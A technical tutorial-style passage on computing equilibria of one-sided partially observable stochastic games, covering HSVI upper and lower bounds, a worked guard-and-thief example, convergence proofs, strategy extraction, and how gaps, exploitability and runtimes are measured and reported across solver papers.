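Cutting the game short also distorts the strategy near the end. In the two-shift game, a guard who starts at the vault always goes to the shop next, because a vault break-in can't start in the last shift. If the night had a third shift, the attacker could start on the vault in the second, when this guard is certain to be away. A solver could reduce the problem by accurately estimating the future value of each situation where the game is cut off, but that value depends on what the defender believes at that point. Many histories lead to the same belief, and the tree stores a separate copy of the future for each one.

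## Solving games without a fixed end

In a one-sided game, a solver can replace the game tree's many copies of future play with a single *value function*, which gives the defender's expected payoff for each belief if both sides play optimally from there. A solver cannot list all the function's values because there are infinitely many beliefs. But the function has a simple shape, so a solver can bound it from above and below with finitely many lines and points.

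### A thief who changes hiding places

In this example, the guard's two targets are a vault worth 100 and a shop worth 50, and a thief can rob either in a single night. The game never ends and has a discount factor of 0.9. Each night starts with the thief hidden at one of the targets. The guard picks a post at the same moment as the thief picks the next night's hiding place. The thief robs the current target unless the guard is there. The guard never learns where the thief was or what is missing, but the thief sees everything the guard does.

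The state is the thief's current hiding place, and the belief b is the probability that the thief is at the vault tonight. Payoffs are the guard's, so they are negative.

This game can be solved by hand. From tomorrow on it repeats the one-shot game, which costs the guard 33.3 a night on average, and losing 33.3 every night from tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 33.3/(1 − 0.9) = 300 today. Tonight the guard expects to lose 50(1 − b) at the vault or 100b at the shop, and picks the smaller. The value function is therefore

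```
V*(b) = −300 − min(50(1 − b), 100b)
```

It equals −300 when the guard knows where the thief is (b = 0 or b = 1), −325 at b = 1/2, and −333.3 at b = 1/3, where it is lowest.

### Why the value function is convex

Suppose the guard picks a post by tossing a coin every night. The thief's best reply is to hide at the vault every night, and the guard then loses 50 a night. If the thief starts at the vault, the total is −50/(1 − 0.9) = −500. If the thief starts at the shop, the guard loses only 25 on the first night and the total is −475. If the guard believes the thief starts at the vault with probability b, the coin-tossing strategy is worth −500b − 475(1 − b), which is a straight line in b.

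In any one-sided game, the payoff of a fixed defender strategy is a straight line as a function of the belief. The attacker sees the state before acting, so it chooses the best reply for each starting state separately, and the belief only sets the weight on each resulting payoff. An attacker who couldn't see the state would have to use one reply for all states, and the payoff at each belief would be the lowest of several straight lines.

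A solver can therefore store a strategy's value as a list with one number per state, called an *alpha-vector*. The coin-tossing strategy has the vector (−500, −475), where the first number is for the vault.

A defender who knows the belief picks the strategy whose line is highest at that belief. The value function is thus the maximum of many linear functions, which makes it *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In the thief game, two lines are enough: (−300, −350) for guarding the vault tonight and playing optimally afterwards, and (−400, −300) for guarding the shop tonight.

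Convexity also means that free information about the state never lowers the defender's value in a one-sided game. At b = 1/3, for example, telling the guard the thief's hiding place before the first night raises the guard's payoff from −333.3 to −300.

The function can't be arbitrarily steep either. Let L be the lowest reward divided by 1 − γ, and U the highest reward divided by 1 − γ, so that every total payoff lies between them. If the distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, the value changes by at most

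```
κ = (U − L)/2
```

per unit of distance. In the thief game, L = −1,000, U = 0 and κ = 500.

### One stage as a linear programme

The value function satisfies an equation that splits the game into tonight and the rest:

```
V*(b) = max over π₁, min over π₂ of
        [ expected reward now + γ · Σ Pr(a₁, o) · V*(b′) ]
```

Here π₁ gives the defender's probabilities for tonight's actions, π₂ gives the attacker's probabilities in each state, and the sum runs over the defender's actions a₁ and observations o. The defender computes the new belief b′ from π₂ by Bayes' rule, so the attacker's choice affects both tonight's damage and what the defender will believe tomorrow. This one-step game is the *stage game* at b. The maximum and minimum can be taken in either order because the payoff is linear in π₁ and convex in π₂.

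A solver can put any convex guess V for V\* on the right-hand side and compute a new function, HV. If two guesses differ by at most c at every belief, their results differ by at most γc, because the guess affects only the discounted part. Repeating the step therefore converges to V\* from any starting guess.

If the guess is the maximum of k vectors α₁ to α_k, solving the stage game takes one linear programme:

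```
maximise    Σ_s b(s) · v(s)
subject to  v(s) ≤ Σ_a₁ π(a₁) · R(s, a₁, a₂)
                   + γ · Σ_a₁ Σ_o Σ_s′ T(o, s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · w(a₁, o, s′)

for each s and a₂
            w(a₁, o, s′) = Σ_i λ(a₁, o, i) · α_i(s′)    for each a₁, o, s′
            Σ_i λ(a₁, o, i) = π(a₁)                     for each a₁ and o
            Σ_a₁ π(a₁) = 1,   all π and λ ≥ 0
```

The variable v(s) is the payoff the defender secures if the true state is s. It has one constraint for each attacker action, so it can't exceed the defender's payoff against the attacker's best action. λ(a₁, o, i) is the probability of choosing a₁ tonight and, if o follows, continuing with the strategy behind vector i. As in the sequence form, using the joint probability avoids multiplying two unknowns.

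Tonight's probabilities and the chosen continuations make up a complete strategy, so the optimal v(s) values form a new alpha-vector. The dual programme gives the attacker's stage strategy.

The programme grows with the number of stored vectors. With 10 defender actions, 5 observations and 1,000 vectors, it has 50,000 λ variables.

### Why exact value iteration is too slow

In 2016, Horák and Bošanský used this approach in the first algorithm proven to converge for pursuit games with no fixed end. Each iteration computes the exact value function of the game with t rounds from that of the game with t − 1 rounds. The iteration starts from a poor estimate and checks the corners where the estimate's lines meet. If the linear programme finds a better first move at some corner, the algorithm adds the vectors that start with that move. When no corner can be improved, the estimate is exact everywhere,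 because an error at any belief implies an error at some corner.

The pursuers earn γ^τ for catching the evader in round τ, so after t iterations the error is at most γᵗ. With γ = 0.95, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 90 iterations. Game trees are infeasible at that horizon, but here storage doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of rounds. In an example with three places, where the pursuer should always move at random, one vector represents the optimal strategy for the endless game.

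But other games need many vectors, and finding them all takes a lot of computation. For each first move, the algorithm considers every way of assigning a continuation to each position the pursuers might move to. Two pursuers with four moves each have up to 16 joint moves. If there are 16 resulting positions with 10 vectors each, there are 10¹⁶ assignments. The algorithm also does this for beliefs that could never arise from the starting position.

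### An upper and a lower bound

*Heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI) approximates the value function, working only on beliefs that affect the value at the start. Smith and Simmons introduced it in 2004 for POMDPs, which have no opponent. Horák and Bošanský adapted it to pursuit games in 2016. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) extended it to all discounted one-sided games.

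HSVI keeps two functions, one below V\* and one above. The lower bound is the maximum of a set of alpha-vectors. The set starts with a single vector, the defender's value from choosing uniformly at random at every stage. In the thief game, that is the coin-tossing vector (−500, −475). Each vector is a valid lower bound because the defender has a strategy that guarantees it.

The upper bound is a set of points, each with a belief and a payoff that the defender can't exceed at that belief. The first points, one per state, come from solving an easier game in which the defender sees everything that has happened, including the current state. The extra information can only help the defender, so the payoffs are valid upper bounds. In the thief game, a guard who sees the thief's hiding place goes there every night and loses nothing, so both points have value 0.

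The upper bound follows the lowest straight lines connecting its points, which is valid because a convex function lies below its chords. Where a line would be steeper than κ, HSVI uses a shallower one, and the proof of termination depends on this limit on steepness.

### One update, with numbers

Suppose the guard starts with b = 1/2. The lower bound there is (−500 − 475)/2 = −487.5 and the upper bound is 0, so the gap is 487.5. An update solves the stage game at this belief twice, once with each bound as the value of future play.

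The lower bound assumes that the guard tosses coins from tomorrow on, so the thief will go to the vault. This future play is worth −500 tomorrow, or −450 discounted to today. Tonight the guard's best post is the vault, with an expected loss of 25, compared with 50 at the shop. The value is −25 − 450 = −475. The strategy "vault tonight, coin tosses afterwards" gives a new vector, (−450, −500).

With the upper bound, the future value is 0, so the total value is just tonight's −25. HSVI adds the point (1/2, −25). The gap at the starting belief is now 450.

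Both updates also improve the bounds at other beliefs. For example, the upper bound at b = 1/4 drops from 0 to −12.5, the average of the upper bounds at b = 0 and b = 1/2.

The search then moves to the next belief, which is b = 1 because the thief was certain to choose the vault in the lower-bound game. The guard has two vectors to combine for the following night, (−500, −475) and (−450, −500). Using the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 guarantees −483.3 wherever the thief goes. This mixture puts the guard at the vault with probability 2/3, as in the one-shot equilibrium.

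The update at b = 1 gives a lower value of 0.9 × (−483.3) = −435. The upper value is 0.9 × (−25) = −22.5, because the thief can now make the belief 1/2, where the upper bound is lowest. If the search turned back at this point, it would update the starting belief again with the better numbers:

| Step | Belief | Lower bound, before and after | Upper bound, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 1/2 | −487.5 → −475 | 0 → −25 |
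| One night ahead | 1 | −450 → −435 | 0 → −22.5 |
| Back at the start | 1/2 | −460 → −455.5 | −25 → −47.5 |

The gap between the bounds is now 408, and the true value of −325 lies between them. The lower bound at the start had already risen from −475 to −460 before the third update, because the vector found at b = 1 also gives a better bound at b = 1/2. HSVI updates on the way out and on the way back because an improvement at a later stage takes one update per stage to reach the start.

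### Choosing where to look

At each belief, the forward search takes an optimistic defender strategy from the upper-bound stage game and an optimistic attacker strategy from the lower-bound stage game. Together, these strategies determine the probability of each pair of defender action and observation, and the new belief that follows it.

The combination has a useful property. Scored with the upper bound as the future, this pair of strategies pays the defender at least the upper stage game's value, because the attacker isn't using the best strategy for that game. Scored with the lower bound, it pays at most the lower stage game's value, because the defender isn't using the best strategy for that one. The reward tonight is the same in both scores, so

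```
gap at b after the update  ≤  γ · Σ Pr(a₁, o) · (gap at b′)
```

A large gap at the current belief must therefore come from large gaps at the beliefs these two strategies lead to, so the solver can ignore all other beliefs.

Gaps further ahead also matter less, because of discounting. If the user wants a gap of at most ε at the start, the tolerance at depth t, meaning t stages ahead, is

```
ρ(0) = ε
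ρ(t + 1) = (ρ(t) − 2κD) / γ
```

In the original HSVI for POMDPs, the tolerance at depth t is ε/γᵗ. The version for games subtracts a small amount that depends on a radius D at each depth. The tolerance must still grow without limit, so D must be smaller than (1 − γ)ε/(2κ).

In the thief game with ε = 10, D has to be below 0.001. With D = 0.0005, the tolerance after t nights is 5 + 5/0.9ᵗ, which is 10 at the start, 19 after ten nights and 46 after twenty. A gap of 46 after twenty nights adds only 46 × 0.9²⁰ = 5.6 to the gap at the start.

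One pass of the search, called a trial, goes as follows:

1. At the current belief, solve both stage games and update both bounds.
2. For each action and observation, work out how far the gap at the next belief exceeds the tolerance for that depth, and multiply the excess by the probability of getting there.
3. If the largest product is positive, move to that belief and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise turn back, updating each belief on the path again.

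HSVI runs trials from the starting belief until the gap there is at most ε.

### Why the search ends

Every trial is finite because the gap never exceeds U − L and the tolerance grows without limit with depth. In the thief game, the largest initial gap at any belief is 500, and the tolerance passes 500 at depth 44, so no trial extends more than 43 nights ahead.

We still need to show that there are finitely many trials. This is harder in a game than in a POMDP, where finitely many actions and observations can lead to only finitely many beliefs by a given depth. An attacker can mix actions in any proportion, and so can lead the defender to infinitely many beliefs, including some arbitrarily close to a belief the solver has already dealt with. The subtracted term 2κD handles this difficulty.

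If a trial turns back at a belief b at depth t, all the beliefs that could follow have gaps within the tolerance ρ(t + 1). By the inequality above, the update at b leaves a gap of at most γρ(t + 1), which equals ρ(t) − 2κD. Each bound changes by at most κ per unit of distance, so the gap changes by at most 2κ per unit. Every belief within distance D of b therefore has a gap of at most ρ(t), and the search will never again enter that neighbourhood at depth t.

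Any two trials that turn back at the same depth therefore do so at beliefs more than D apart. Only finitely many points that far apart fit in the space of beliefs, so the trials must eventually stop, and they stop only when the gap at the starting belief is at most ε.

The argument gives only a very loose limit on the number of trials. In the thief game, beliefs lie on a segment of length 2 (from certainty of the vault to certainty of the shop), which can hold at most 4,000 points more than 0.0005 apart. With 44 possible depths, the limit is 176,000 trials. Each additional state adds a dimension and multiplies the number of points by a factor in the thousands. The theorem guarantees an answer for any ε, but gives little indication of how long a real game will take.

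The 2017 version of the proof uses a constant that is too small for games with more than four states. Horák and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between beliefs and took U − L as the most the value can change per unit of distance. Suppose a game has 16 states and a strategy earns U in eight of them and L in the others. The uniform beliefs over each group of eight are 0.5 apart, but their values differ by U − L, twice what this constant allows. Measuring distance by the sum of absolute differences, with κ = (U − L)/2, repairs the proof for any number of states.

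### From bounds to strategies

Finding a game's value function doesn't by itself produce a good strategy. In a POMDP, the decision-maker can solve the one-step problem at the current belief and take the best action, but this can fail badly in a game. In the thief game, suppose the solver has found V\* exactly and the belief is 1/3. The guard expects to lose 33.3 tonight at either post, so always guarding the shop looks as good as any other choice. A thief who learns that the guard does this will hide at the vault every night and take 100 each time.

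The defender therefore has to remember more than a belief. The fix is to carry a *promise*, a vector stating the least that the strategy must still deliver in each state. Each night the defender:

1. solves the stage-game programme at the current belief, with the extra constraint that the payoff v(s) is at least the promise in every state
2. draws an action from the resulting probabilities
3. takes as the new promise the continuation vector that the programme chose for that action and the observation that followed
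4. updates the belief, assuming the attacker plays the strategy from the solution.

This adapts *continual re-solving*, the technique behind the 2017 poker program DeepStack.

Suppose the thief game starts at b = 1/2 with exact bounds. The guard goes to the vault, and the promise for the next night is −333.3 in both states. The guard can secure −300 from the nights after that, so the promise allows an expected loss of at most 33.3 on the next night. If the thief is at the vault, this means 100(1 − p) ≤ 33.3, where p is the probability of guarding the vault. If the thief is at the shop, it means 50p ≤ 33.3. Only p = 2/3 satisfies both, so the promise rules out the strategies that the thief could exploit.

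If the attacker behaves unexpectedly, the programme may optimise for the wrong state, but the promise still covers every state.

A valid continuation always exists, because every vector in the lower bound after the first was built from a first step and a combination of earlier vectors. The first vector, for uniform play, is its own continuation. The proof that the defender receives the promised value uses a defender who follows the procedure for K stages and then plays uniformly at random. This defender falls short of the promised value by at most γᴷ(U − L), which is about 5 after 50 nights in the thief game. The shortfall approaches zero as K grows.

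The attacker can compute the defender's belief exactly, so it needs no promise. At each stage, it solves the upper-bound stage game at that belief and plays its strategy from the solution. This limits the defender's total payoff to at most the upper bound at the start.

These strategies form an ε-equilibrium. When both sides play them, the defender's payoff lies between the lower and upper bounds. If only the defender switches strategies, the payoff can't rise above the upper bound, and if only the attacker switches, it can't fall below the lower bound. The bounds differ by at most ε, so neither side can gain more than that.

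The bounds have the required properties throughout the run, so a user can stop HSVI at any time and get a strategy with a guarantee. After the three updates in the table, the guard could already secure −455.5, compared with −487.5 for tossing coins.

If solving a linear programme every night is inconvenient, the guard can instead store, with each vector, the first-step probabilities and the weights on the continuations. The guard then draws a continuation vector at random according to those weights and follows its stored instructions the next night. The guarantee is the same, because the attacker doesn't know which vector the guard has drawn.

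### Savings that keep the guarantee

Every update adds to the sets of vectors and points that represent the two bounds, and larger sets make every later programme slower, so solvers prune them. An old vector is redundant if a new one is at least as good in every state, because any strategy that used the old vector as a continuation can use the new one and do no worse. In the thief game, the update at b = 1 produces the vector (−435, −485), which is better than (−450, −500) in both states, so the solver can drop the older one. An upper-bound point is redundant if its payoff is higher than the current bound at the same belief. The original point (1, 0) becomes redundant once the solver has found (1, −22.5). Horák and colleagues pruned each set whenever it had grown by 20%.

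Defenders also usually know part of the state. Pursuers know their own positions and are uncertain only about the evader's. On a three-by-three grid with two pursuers, the game that Horák and colleagues tested has 143 states, but the belief covers at most nine evader positions. The solver can split the states into groups that the defender can always tell apart and keep a separate value function for each group. This is exact as long as the defender knows the starting group and can work out the next one from each action and observation. It shrinks both the linear programmes and the search space.

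Loosening the target in the early trials also saves time. Horák and colleagues wanted a final gap of 1, but set the target for each trial to 0.25 + 0.9 × (current gap − 0.25). For the thief game's first trial this would be about 439 instead of 10, which keeps the trial short. The target tightens as the gap narrows. The guarantee still holds because the final test compares the actual bounds.

The initial bounds also take time to compute, since each requires solving a simpler game with repeated one-step updates. Stopping these updates early is safe if they start from U everywhere for the upper bound and from L everywhere for the lower bound, because every step then gives a valid bound.

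### When later steps count in full

Some games have a natural end but no deadline. A pursuit ends when a pursuer catches the evader, and the pursuers may want to minimize the expected total cost until then, with every step counting equally. Discounting is a special case, since a discount factor of 0.95 is equivalent to a 5% chance that the game ends after each stage.

*Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* (Tomášek, Horák and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for the undiscounted case, where HSVI's proof fails for two reasons. With γ = 1, an update no longer shrinks the error inherited from later beliefs. The tolerance also tightens with depth instead of loosening, because each stage subtracts 2κD and divides by γ = 1, so a trial may never stop going deeper.

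Using a discount factor very close to 1 is a poor way around this, because the radius D must be smaller than (1 − γ)²ε divided by the range of the rewards. For the thief game with ε = 10, this bound is 0.001 at γ = 0.9, 0.00001 at γ = 0.99, and 0.0000001 at γ = 0.999. Tomášek and colleagues also tried HSVI with very large discount factors on a pursuit game and found it infeasible.

The algorithm assumes that every step before the goal has a positive cost for the defender, and that a defender who moves uniformly at random will reach the goal at a finite expected cost, whatever the attacker does. The second assumption excludes pursuits in which the evader sees each move before replying and can dodge forever. Patrols that protect targets indefinitely have no goal state, so the algorithm doesn't apply to them.

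Under these assumptions the solver can cut the game after k stages and assume that the defender plays at random from then on. The value of this *k-cutoff game* is a lower bound on the defender's true value, because the defender could choose to play that way. To see how far below it can be, let c be the smallest cost of a step, C₀ the expected cost of random play from the start, and C_max its expected cost from the worst belief. A game that lasts k stages costs at least kc. Optimal play costs no more than C₀ on average, so the chance of lasting that long is at most C₀/(kc). The games that do last cost at most C_max more. The error is therefore at most

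```
C₀ · C_max / (k · c)
```

In the pursuit with three places, suppose each round costs 1 and random movement catches the evader with probability 1/3 per round. Random play then takes three rounds on average from any belief, so reaching an error of 0.1 requires k = 3 × 3/0.1 = 90. If random play took 50 rounds on average, k would be 25,000. The required depth grows in proportion to 1/ε here, but only with the logarithm of 1/ε when there is discounting.

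Each k-cutoff game can be turned into a discounted game that HSVI can solve. The state includes the number of stages left, and each reward is divided by the discount that will later apply to it, which cancels the discounting. Tracking the stages left multiplies the number of states by k + 1, so a game with 100 states and a cutoff of 25,000 would have about 2.5 million. The defender always knows how many stages are left, so beliefs still cover only the original 100 states, but the solver needs a separate value function for each number of stages left.

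To avoid such depths, Tomášek and colleagues start with a small k and increase it step by step. They also maintain an upper bound on the value of the full game. The algorithm stops once this bound is close enough to the lower bound from the current cutoff game, which can happen long before k reaches the depth in the formula.

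## What an approximation gap measures

HSVI stops when its upper and lower bounds at the starting belief are close enough. Other solvers stop when their values barely change from one iteration to the next, or when the bounds on a mixed-integer programme almost meet. Some researchers report how much a trained opponent could win. A result of 0.01 on one of these measures can allow a hundred times more error than 0.01 on another.

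### Five measures of accuracy

Let V\*(b) be the game's true value at belief b, b₀ the starting belief, and V a solver's estimate of V\*. Let u(σ₁, σ₂) be the defender's expected payoff when the defender follows strategy σ₁ and the attacker follows σ₂. Let HV be the estimate obtained by updating V once more at every belief.

```
gap                V_up(b₀) − V_low(b₀),  both bounds proven
value error        max over b of |V(b) − V*(b)|
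exploitability     max over σ₁′ of u(σ₁′, σ₂)  −  min over σ₂′ of u(σ₁, σ₂′)
Bellman residual   max over b of |HV(b) − V(b)|
optimality gap     best bound − best solution found, for a mixed-integer programme
```

A solver can compute the *gap* without knowing the true value, but computing the *value error* requires it. Researchers rarely know the true value, so they use a more accurate solver's answer as a *reference*. If the reference is off by up to r, the real error can exceed the measured error by up to r.

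The *exploitability* of a pair of strategies is the sum of what each side could gain by switching to a best response. The *Bellman residual* is the largest change that one more update would make. The *optimality gap* applies to a mathematical programme rather than a game, and is the difference between the best objective value still possible and the best one found so far.

### What each measure guarantees

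The gap between the upper and lower bounds limits the error in the estimated value of the game at the starting belief. After three updates of the thief game, the gap is 408, so any estimate between the bounds is within 408 of the true value, and the midpoint is within 204. HSVI's bounds also come with strategies for both sides, so the gap limits how exploitable those strategies are.

The reverse holds if the best responses are exact. When the guard covers the 100 target with probability 0.6 and the attacker always strikes it, the guard loses at most 40 on average and the attacker is guaranteed only 0. The exploitability of 40 is therefore also the gap between these two proven bounds.

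The definition varies between papers. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) reports exploitability for one player's strategy only, and some software divides the sum by the number of players. In this example, the guard's exploitability is 6.7, the average over both players is 20, and the sum is 40.

A small value error doesn't make a strategy safe. In the thief game, a guard who knows V\* exactly but always chooses the shop can lose 933.3 in total from belief 1/3, instead of 333.3. The guard's strategy is therefore exploitable by 600, even though the value error is zero.

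A poor value estimate can also produce an optimal strategy. Adding 50 to V\* at every belief creates a value error of 50, but it shifts every stage-game payoff by the same constant, so the attacker's optimal choices stay the same.

The residual limits the value error, but the limit depends heavily on the discount factor γ. Because each update shrinks errors by at least a factor of γ, a residual of δ implies

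```
max |V − V*|  ≤  max |V − HV| + max |HV − V*|
              ≤  δ + γ · max |V − V*|

so   max |V − V*|  ≤  δ / (1 − γ)
```

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the value error can be as large as 1. This happens, for example, when V is too high by 1 at every belief, because one update leaves it too high by 0.99, a change of only 0.01. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the solver has to continue until the change falls to 0.0001. If each change is 0.99 times the previous one, this takes about 458 more iterations.

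The formula also requires measuring the residual at every belief, which a solver that updates only some beliefs doesn't do. *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation* (Hammar and Alpcan) replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite set of representatives, and stops when no representative's value changes by more than 0.01. At γ = 0.99, this guarantees that the computed value is within about 1 of the coarser game's value, which may differ from the original game's.

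A separate limit on that difference has been proven for when each belief maps to a single representative. If V\* varies by at most ε among beliefs with the same representative, the coarser game's values are off by at most ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a variation of 0.1 allows an error of up to 10. In the smallest test game, the actual error was below this limit, and the limit became more accurate as the grid of representatives became finer.

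| Known quantity | What it guarantees | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of g | Value error at most g at the starting belief | The estimate lies between the bounds |
| Gap of g | Exploitability at most g | The bounds come with strategies |
| Exploitability of η | Gap of η | Both best responses are exact |
| Residual of δ | Value error at most δ/(1 − γ) | The solver checks every belief |
| Value error of e | Residual at most (1 + γ)e | None |
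| Value error of e | No useful limit on exploitability | The defender plays from the belief alone |

### The optimality gap of a mixed-integer programme

Solvers for one-shot games, such as DOBSS and ERASER, use mixed-integer programmes and usually stop once the relative optimality gap is small enough. The relative gap is the absolute gap divided by the size of the best solution's objective value. CPLEX and Gurobi, two widely used commercial solvers, stop by default at 0.01%.

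Relative gaps can be misleading when the optimal value is near zero. In the two-target commitment game, the defender's optimum is 0. If a solver has found p = 0.51 and proved an upper bound of 0, the absolute gap is 0.02 and the relative gap is 100%. At p = 0.5001, the absolute gap falls to 0.0002, but the relative gap is still 100%.

A closed optimality gap also does not show that the programme describes the game correctly. ERASER-C can solve its programme for the five-flight example exactly and return a value of 1, when the true value is −0.2.

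The large constant M is another source of error. By default, commercial solvers treat a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. If a yes-or-no variable is 0.99999 and M is a million, the constraint that should force the attacker to choose a best response allows a target worth up to 10 less to the attacker than the best one. The solver may then report a gap of zero even though the attacker in its solution chooses a target that no real attacker would choose. A smaller M reduces this problem.

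Strategy generation needs similar care when a mixed-integer programme finds the best responses. Suppose the search for the attacker's best route stops early, after finding a route worth 39.6 and proving that none is worth more than 40. The upper bound on the defender's loss is then 40. If the solver uses 39.6 instead, the true value of the game may lie outside its reported bounds.

### When the opponent is a learned one

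Computing exact exploitability can be as hard as solving the game. Finding the defender's best response to a fixed attacker strategy means solving a POMDP, which is PSPACE-hard in general. For large games, researchers often use reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, to train an opponent and then measure how much that opponent wins.

Hammar and Alpcan use this method on a network with 500 components, which is too large for HSVI. They train a best response to each side's strategy and subtract one resulting payoff from the other. A trained defender wins at most as much as a perfect one, and a trained attacker takes at most as much as a perfect one. Both errors make the difference smaller, so

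```
estimated exploitability  ≤  true exploitability
```

The estimate can be negative. The guard who covers the 100 target with probability 0.6 has an exploitability of 6.7. If the trained attacker strikes each target half the time, it gains 35, and the estimate is 1.7. If training leaves it always striking the 50 target, it gains 30, and the estimate is −3.3.

The estimate is least reliable when a successful attack requires many correct moves before any reward. In the two-shift game, a guard who stays at the shop all night loses 100 to a vault break-in, which is 80 more than necessary. An attacker that learns shift by shift, and usually abandons the vault after the first shift, may never discover that the break-in works. A bad strategy can therefore look better in a game where successful attacks are harder to learn.

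A high exploitability estimate proves that the strategy is weak, but a low one shows only that one opponent with one training budget found little to exploit. Training several opponents and keeping the strongest result improves the estimate, though it is still not an upper bound on exploitability.

### What "time to gap" leaves out

The time a solver takes to reach a fixed gap depends on the units of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the gap, the value error, the exploitability and the residual by ten, but leaves the game strategically the same. Horák and colleagues therefore scaled the payoffs of each test game to a range of 100 before timing how long HSVI took to reach a gap of 1.

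This makes the tolerance 1% of the range, but it can be a much larger share of the actual value. In the pursuit games, catching the evader is worth 100, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. A capture after 40 steps is worth about 13, so a gap of 1 is nearly 8% of its value. After 90 steps, a capture is worth less than 1. The same absolute tolerance is therefore looser relative to the game's value on larger maps, where pursuits take longer.

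A relative tolerance would fix this but create a different problem, because adding a constant to every reward changes the percentage without changing the best strategies. It helps to compare the tolerance with what a simple strategy achieves. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) studies games whose payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1. It proves that a defender with n actions who commits to the best single action gets 1 − 1/(n + 1) on average. With 99 actions this is 0.99, and no strategy can get more than 1, so a tolerance of 0.01 doesn't test a solver on such games.

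The relative size of a gap depends on the discount factor γ. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total can reach 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so a gap of 1 is 5% of the range at 0.95 and 1% at 0.99. The solver also has to do more work at 0.99 because it must look further ahead.

Reported runtimes also depend on whether they include initialisation. Horák and colleagues counted the time HSVI spends on its initial bounds, but stopped this step after 20 seconds if it had not converged. In later experiments, the same group allowed 20 minutes and found that careful initialisation made pursuit games about ten times faster to solve than crude initialisation did. A study that left initialisation out of its runtimes could make a solver look faster by moving work into that step.

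Runtimes also depend on hardware and software. The group's 2017 solver took 27 minutes on the largest intrusion game and 3.5 hours on a smaller but harder one. An improved version later reached the same gap on these games in 560 and 640 seconds, about 3 and 20 times faster, so no single factor converts old runtimes into new ones. The later experiments used one core of an Intel Xeon server processor and the CPLEX linear-programme solver. Solving linear programmes and pruning took around 85% of the time, so a different linear-programme solver could change runtimes substantially.

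A runtime may come from one run or from many. Even a deterministic algorithm's runtime can vary, because the computer doesn't always run the same steps at the same speed. If the test games are random maps, one map of each size isn't enough to tell whether a result is typical.

### Runs that never finish

Solvers often hit the time limit on hard games, which leaves no runtime to report. Horák and colleagues plotted runtimes for the patrolling games that their solver finished within ten hours, and separately showed the share it finished and the average gap left on the others. This presentation is honest, but the runtime curve on its own is too optimistic. At the hardest setting, it leaves out the hardest 40% of games, which the solver didn't finish.

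The results of Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye show how much the choice of summary matters. They compare a new solver, which splits each planning step into two smaller linear programmes, with their own 2025 solver, which uses a single larger one. They also test CFR+ and the HSVI solver for two-sided games. These are the runtimes in seconds on a standard test game called Recycling, at five lengths:

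| Steps | New solver | 2025 solver | CFR+ | HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 5 | 6 | 430 |
| 4 | 36 | 15 | 80 | out of time |
| 5 | 72 | 225 | out of memory | out of time |
| 7 | 84 | 1,969 | out of memory | out of time |
| 10 | 1,616 | 23,798 | out of memory | out of time |

Every run that finished reached an exploitability of 0.05 or less. Finished runs took an average of 367 seconds with the new solver and 43 seconds with CFR+. The CFR+ average is lower only because it excludes the three longest games, on which CFR+ failed.

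A *penalised average* counts each failure as a multiple of the time limit, often two or ten. With a limit of 30,000 seconds and a penalty of two, CFR+ would average about 36,000 seconds and HSVI about 48,000, while the new solver would stay at 367. This ranks the solvers sensibly, but the averages for CFR+ and HSVI mostly reflect the limit and the penalty. For example, a penalty of ten would raise the CFR+ average to about 180,000 seconds.

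The *median* runtime needs no penalty for failures if more than half of the runs finish. It is 72 seconds for the new solver and 225 seconds for the 2025 one. We can't compute a median for CFR+ and HSVI because they failed on most of the games, so we know only that it is longer than the runs they completed. The median also ignores how slow the slowest runs are, which matters to an agency that needs a schedule every day.

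A *performance profile*, which Dolan and Moré introduced in 2002, keeps more of the information. For each factor τ, it gives the share of games on which a solver took at most τ times as long as the fastest solver:

| τ | New solver | 2025 solver | CFR+ | HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 20% |

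The first row shows how often each solver was fastest, and the last rows show how many games it solved. The profile doesn't count failures, so there is no need to choose a penalty for them. But it depends on which solvers are compared. Without the 2025 solver, CFR+ would be the fastest on the three-step game, and its first entry would rise to 20%.

None of these summaries helps if the runs stopped at different accuracies. On the seven-step game Competitive Tiger, the new solver finished in 450 seconds and the 2025 solver in 1,685, which Escudie and colleagues list as a speed-up of 3.7. But the new solver's result was less accurate, with an exploitability of 0.08 compared with 0.06. The older solver may have reached 0.08 well before it stopped, so the speed-up at equal exploitability could be smaller.

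### Two protocols side by side

Horák and colleagues, like Hammar and Alpcan, time solvers for one-sided games using pursuit and patrolling games on small maps. The protocols differ in almost every other respect. The hardware in the first column is from the Horák group's later experiments.

| | Horák and colleagues | Hammar and Alpcan |
|---|---|---|
| What the clock measures | Time to a proven gap at the starting belief | Time to a value error, the largest over all beliefs |
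| Target | 1 | 10 |
| Possible total payoffs | A range of 100 | A range of 200 in the patrolling game |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Reference | None needed | HSVI's value function |
| Time limit | Ten hours | Two hours |
| Result at the limit | Share of games solved and remaining gap | Smallest threshold reached so far |
| Hardware | One core of a server processor | Apple M4 Pro, a laptop-class chip |
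| Runs | Five for each intrusion game | One |

The error target of 10 is much looser than a comparison with the range of 200 suggests. In Hammar and Alpcan's pursuit game, the defender searches one cell per step and catches an evader there with probability 0.5, for a reward of 1. The defender's expected total therefore can't exceed 50, even with perfect information, so an error of 10 is at least a fifth of that total. In their smallest intrusion game, the true value ranges from about −24 to about −16 across all beliefs, so a constant function of −20 would meet the target without distinguishing between beliefs.

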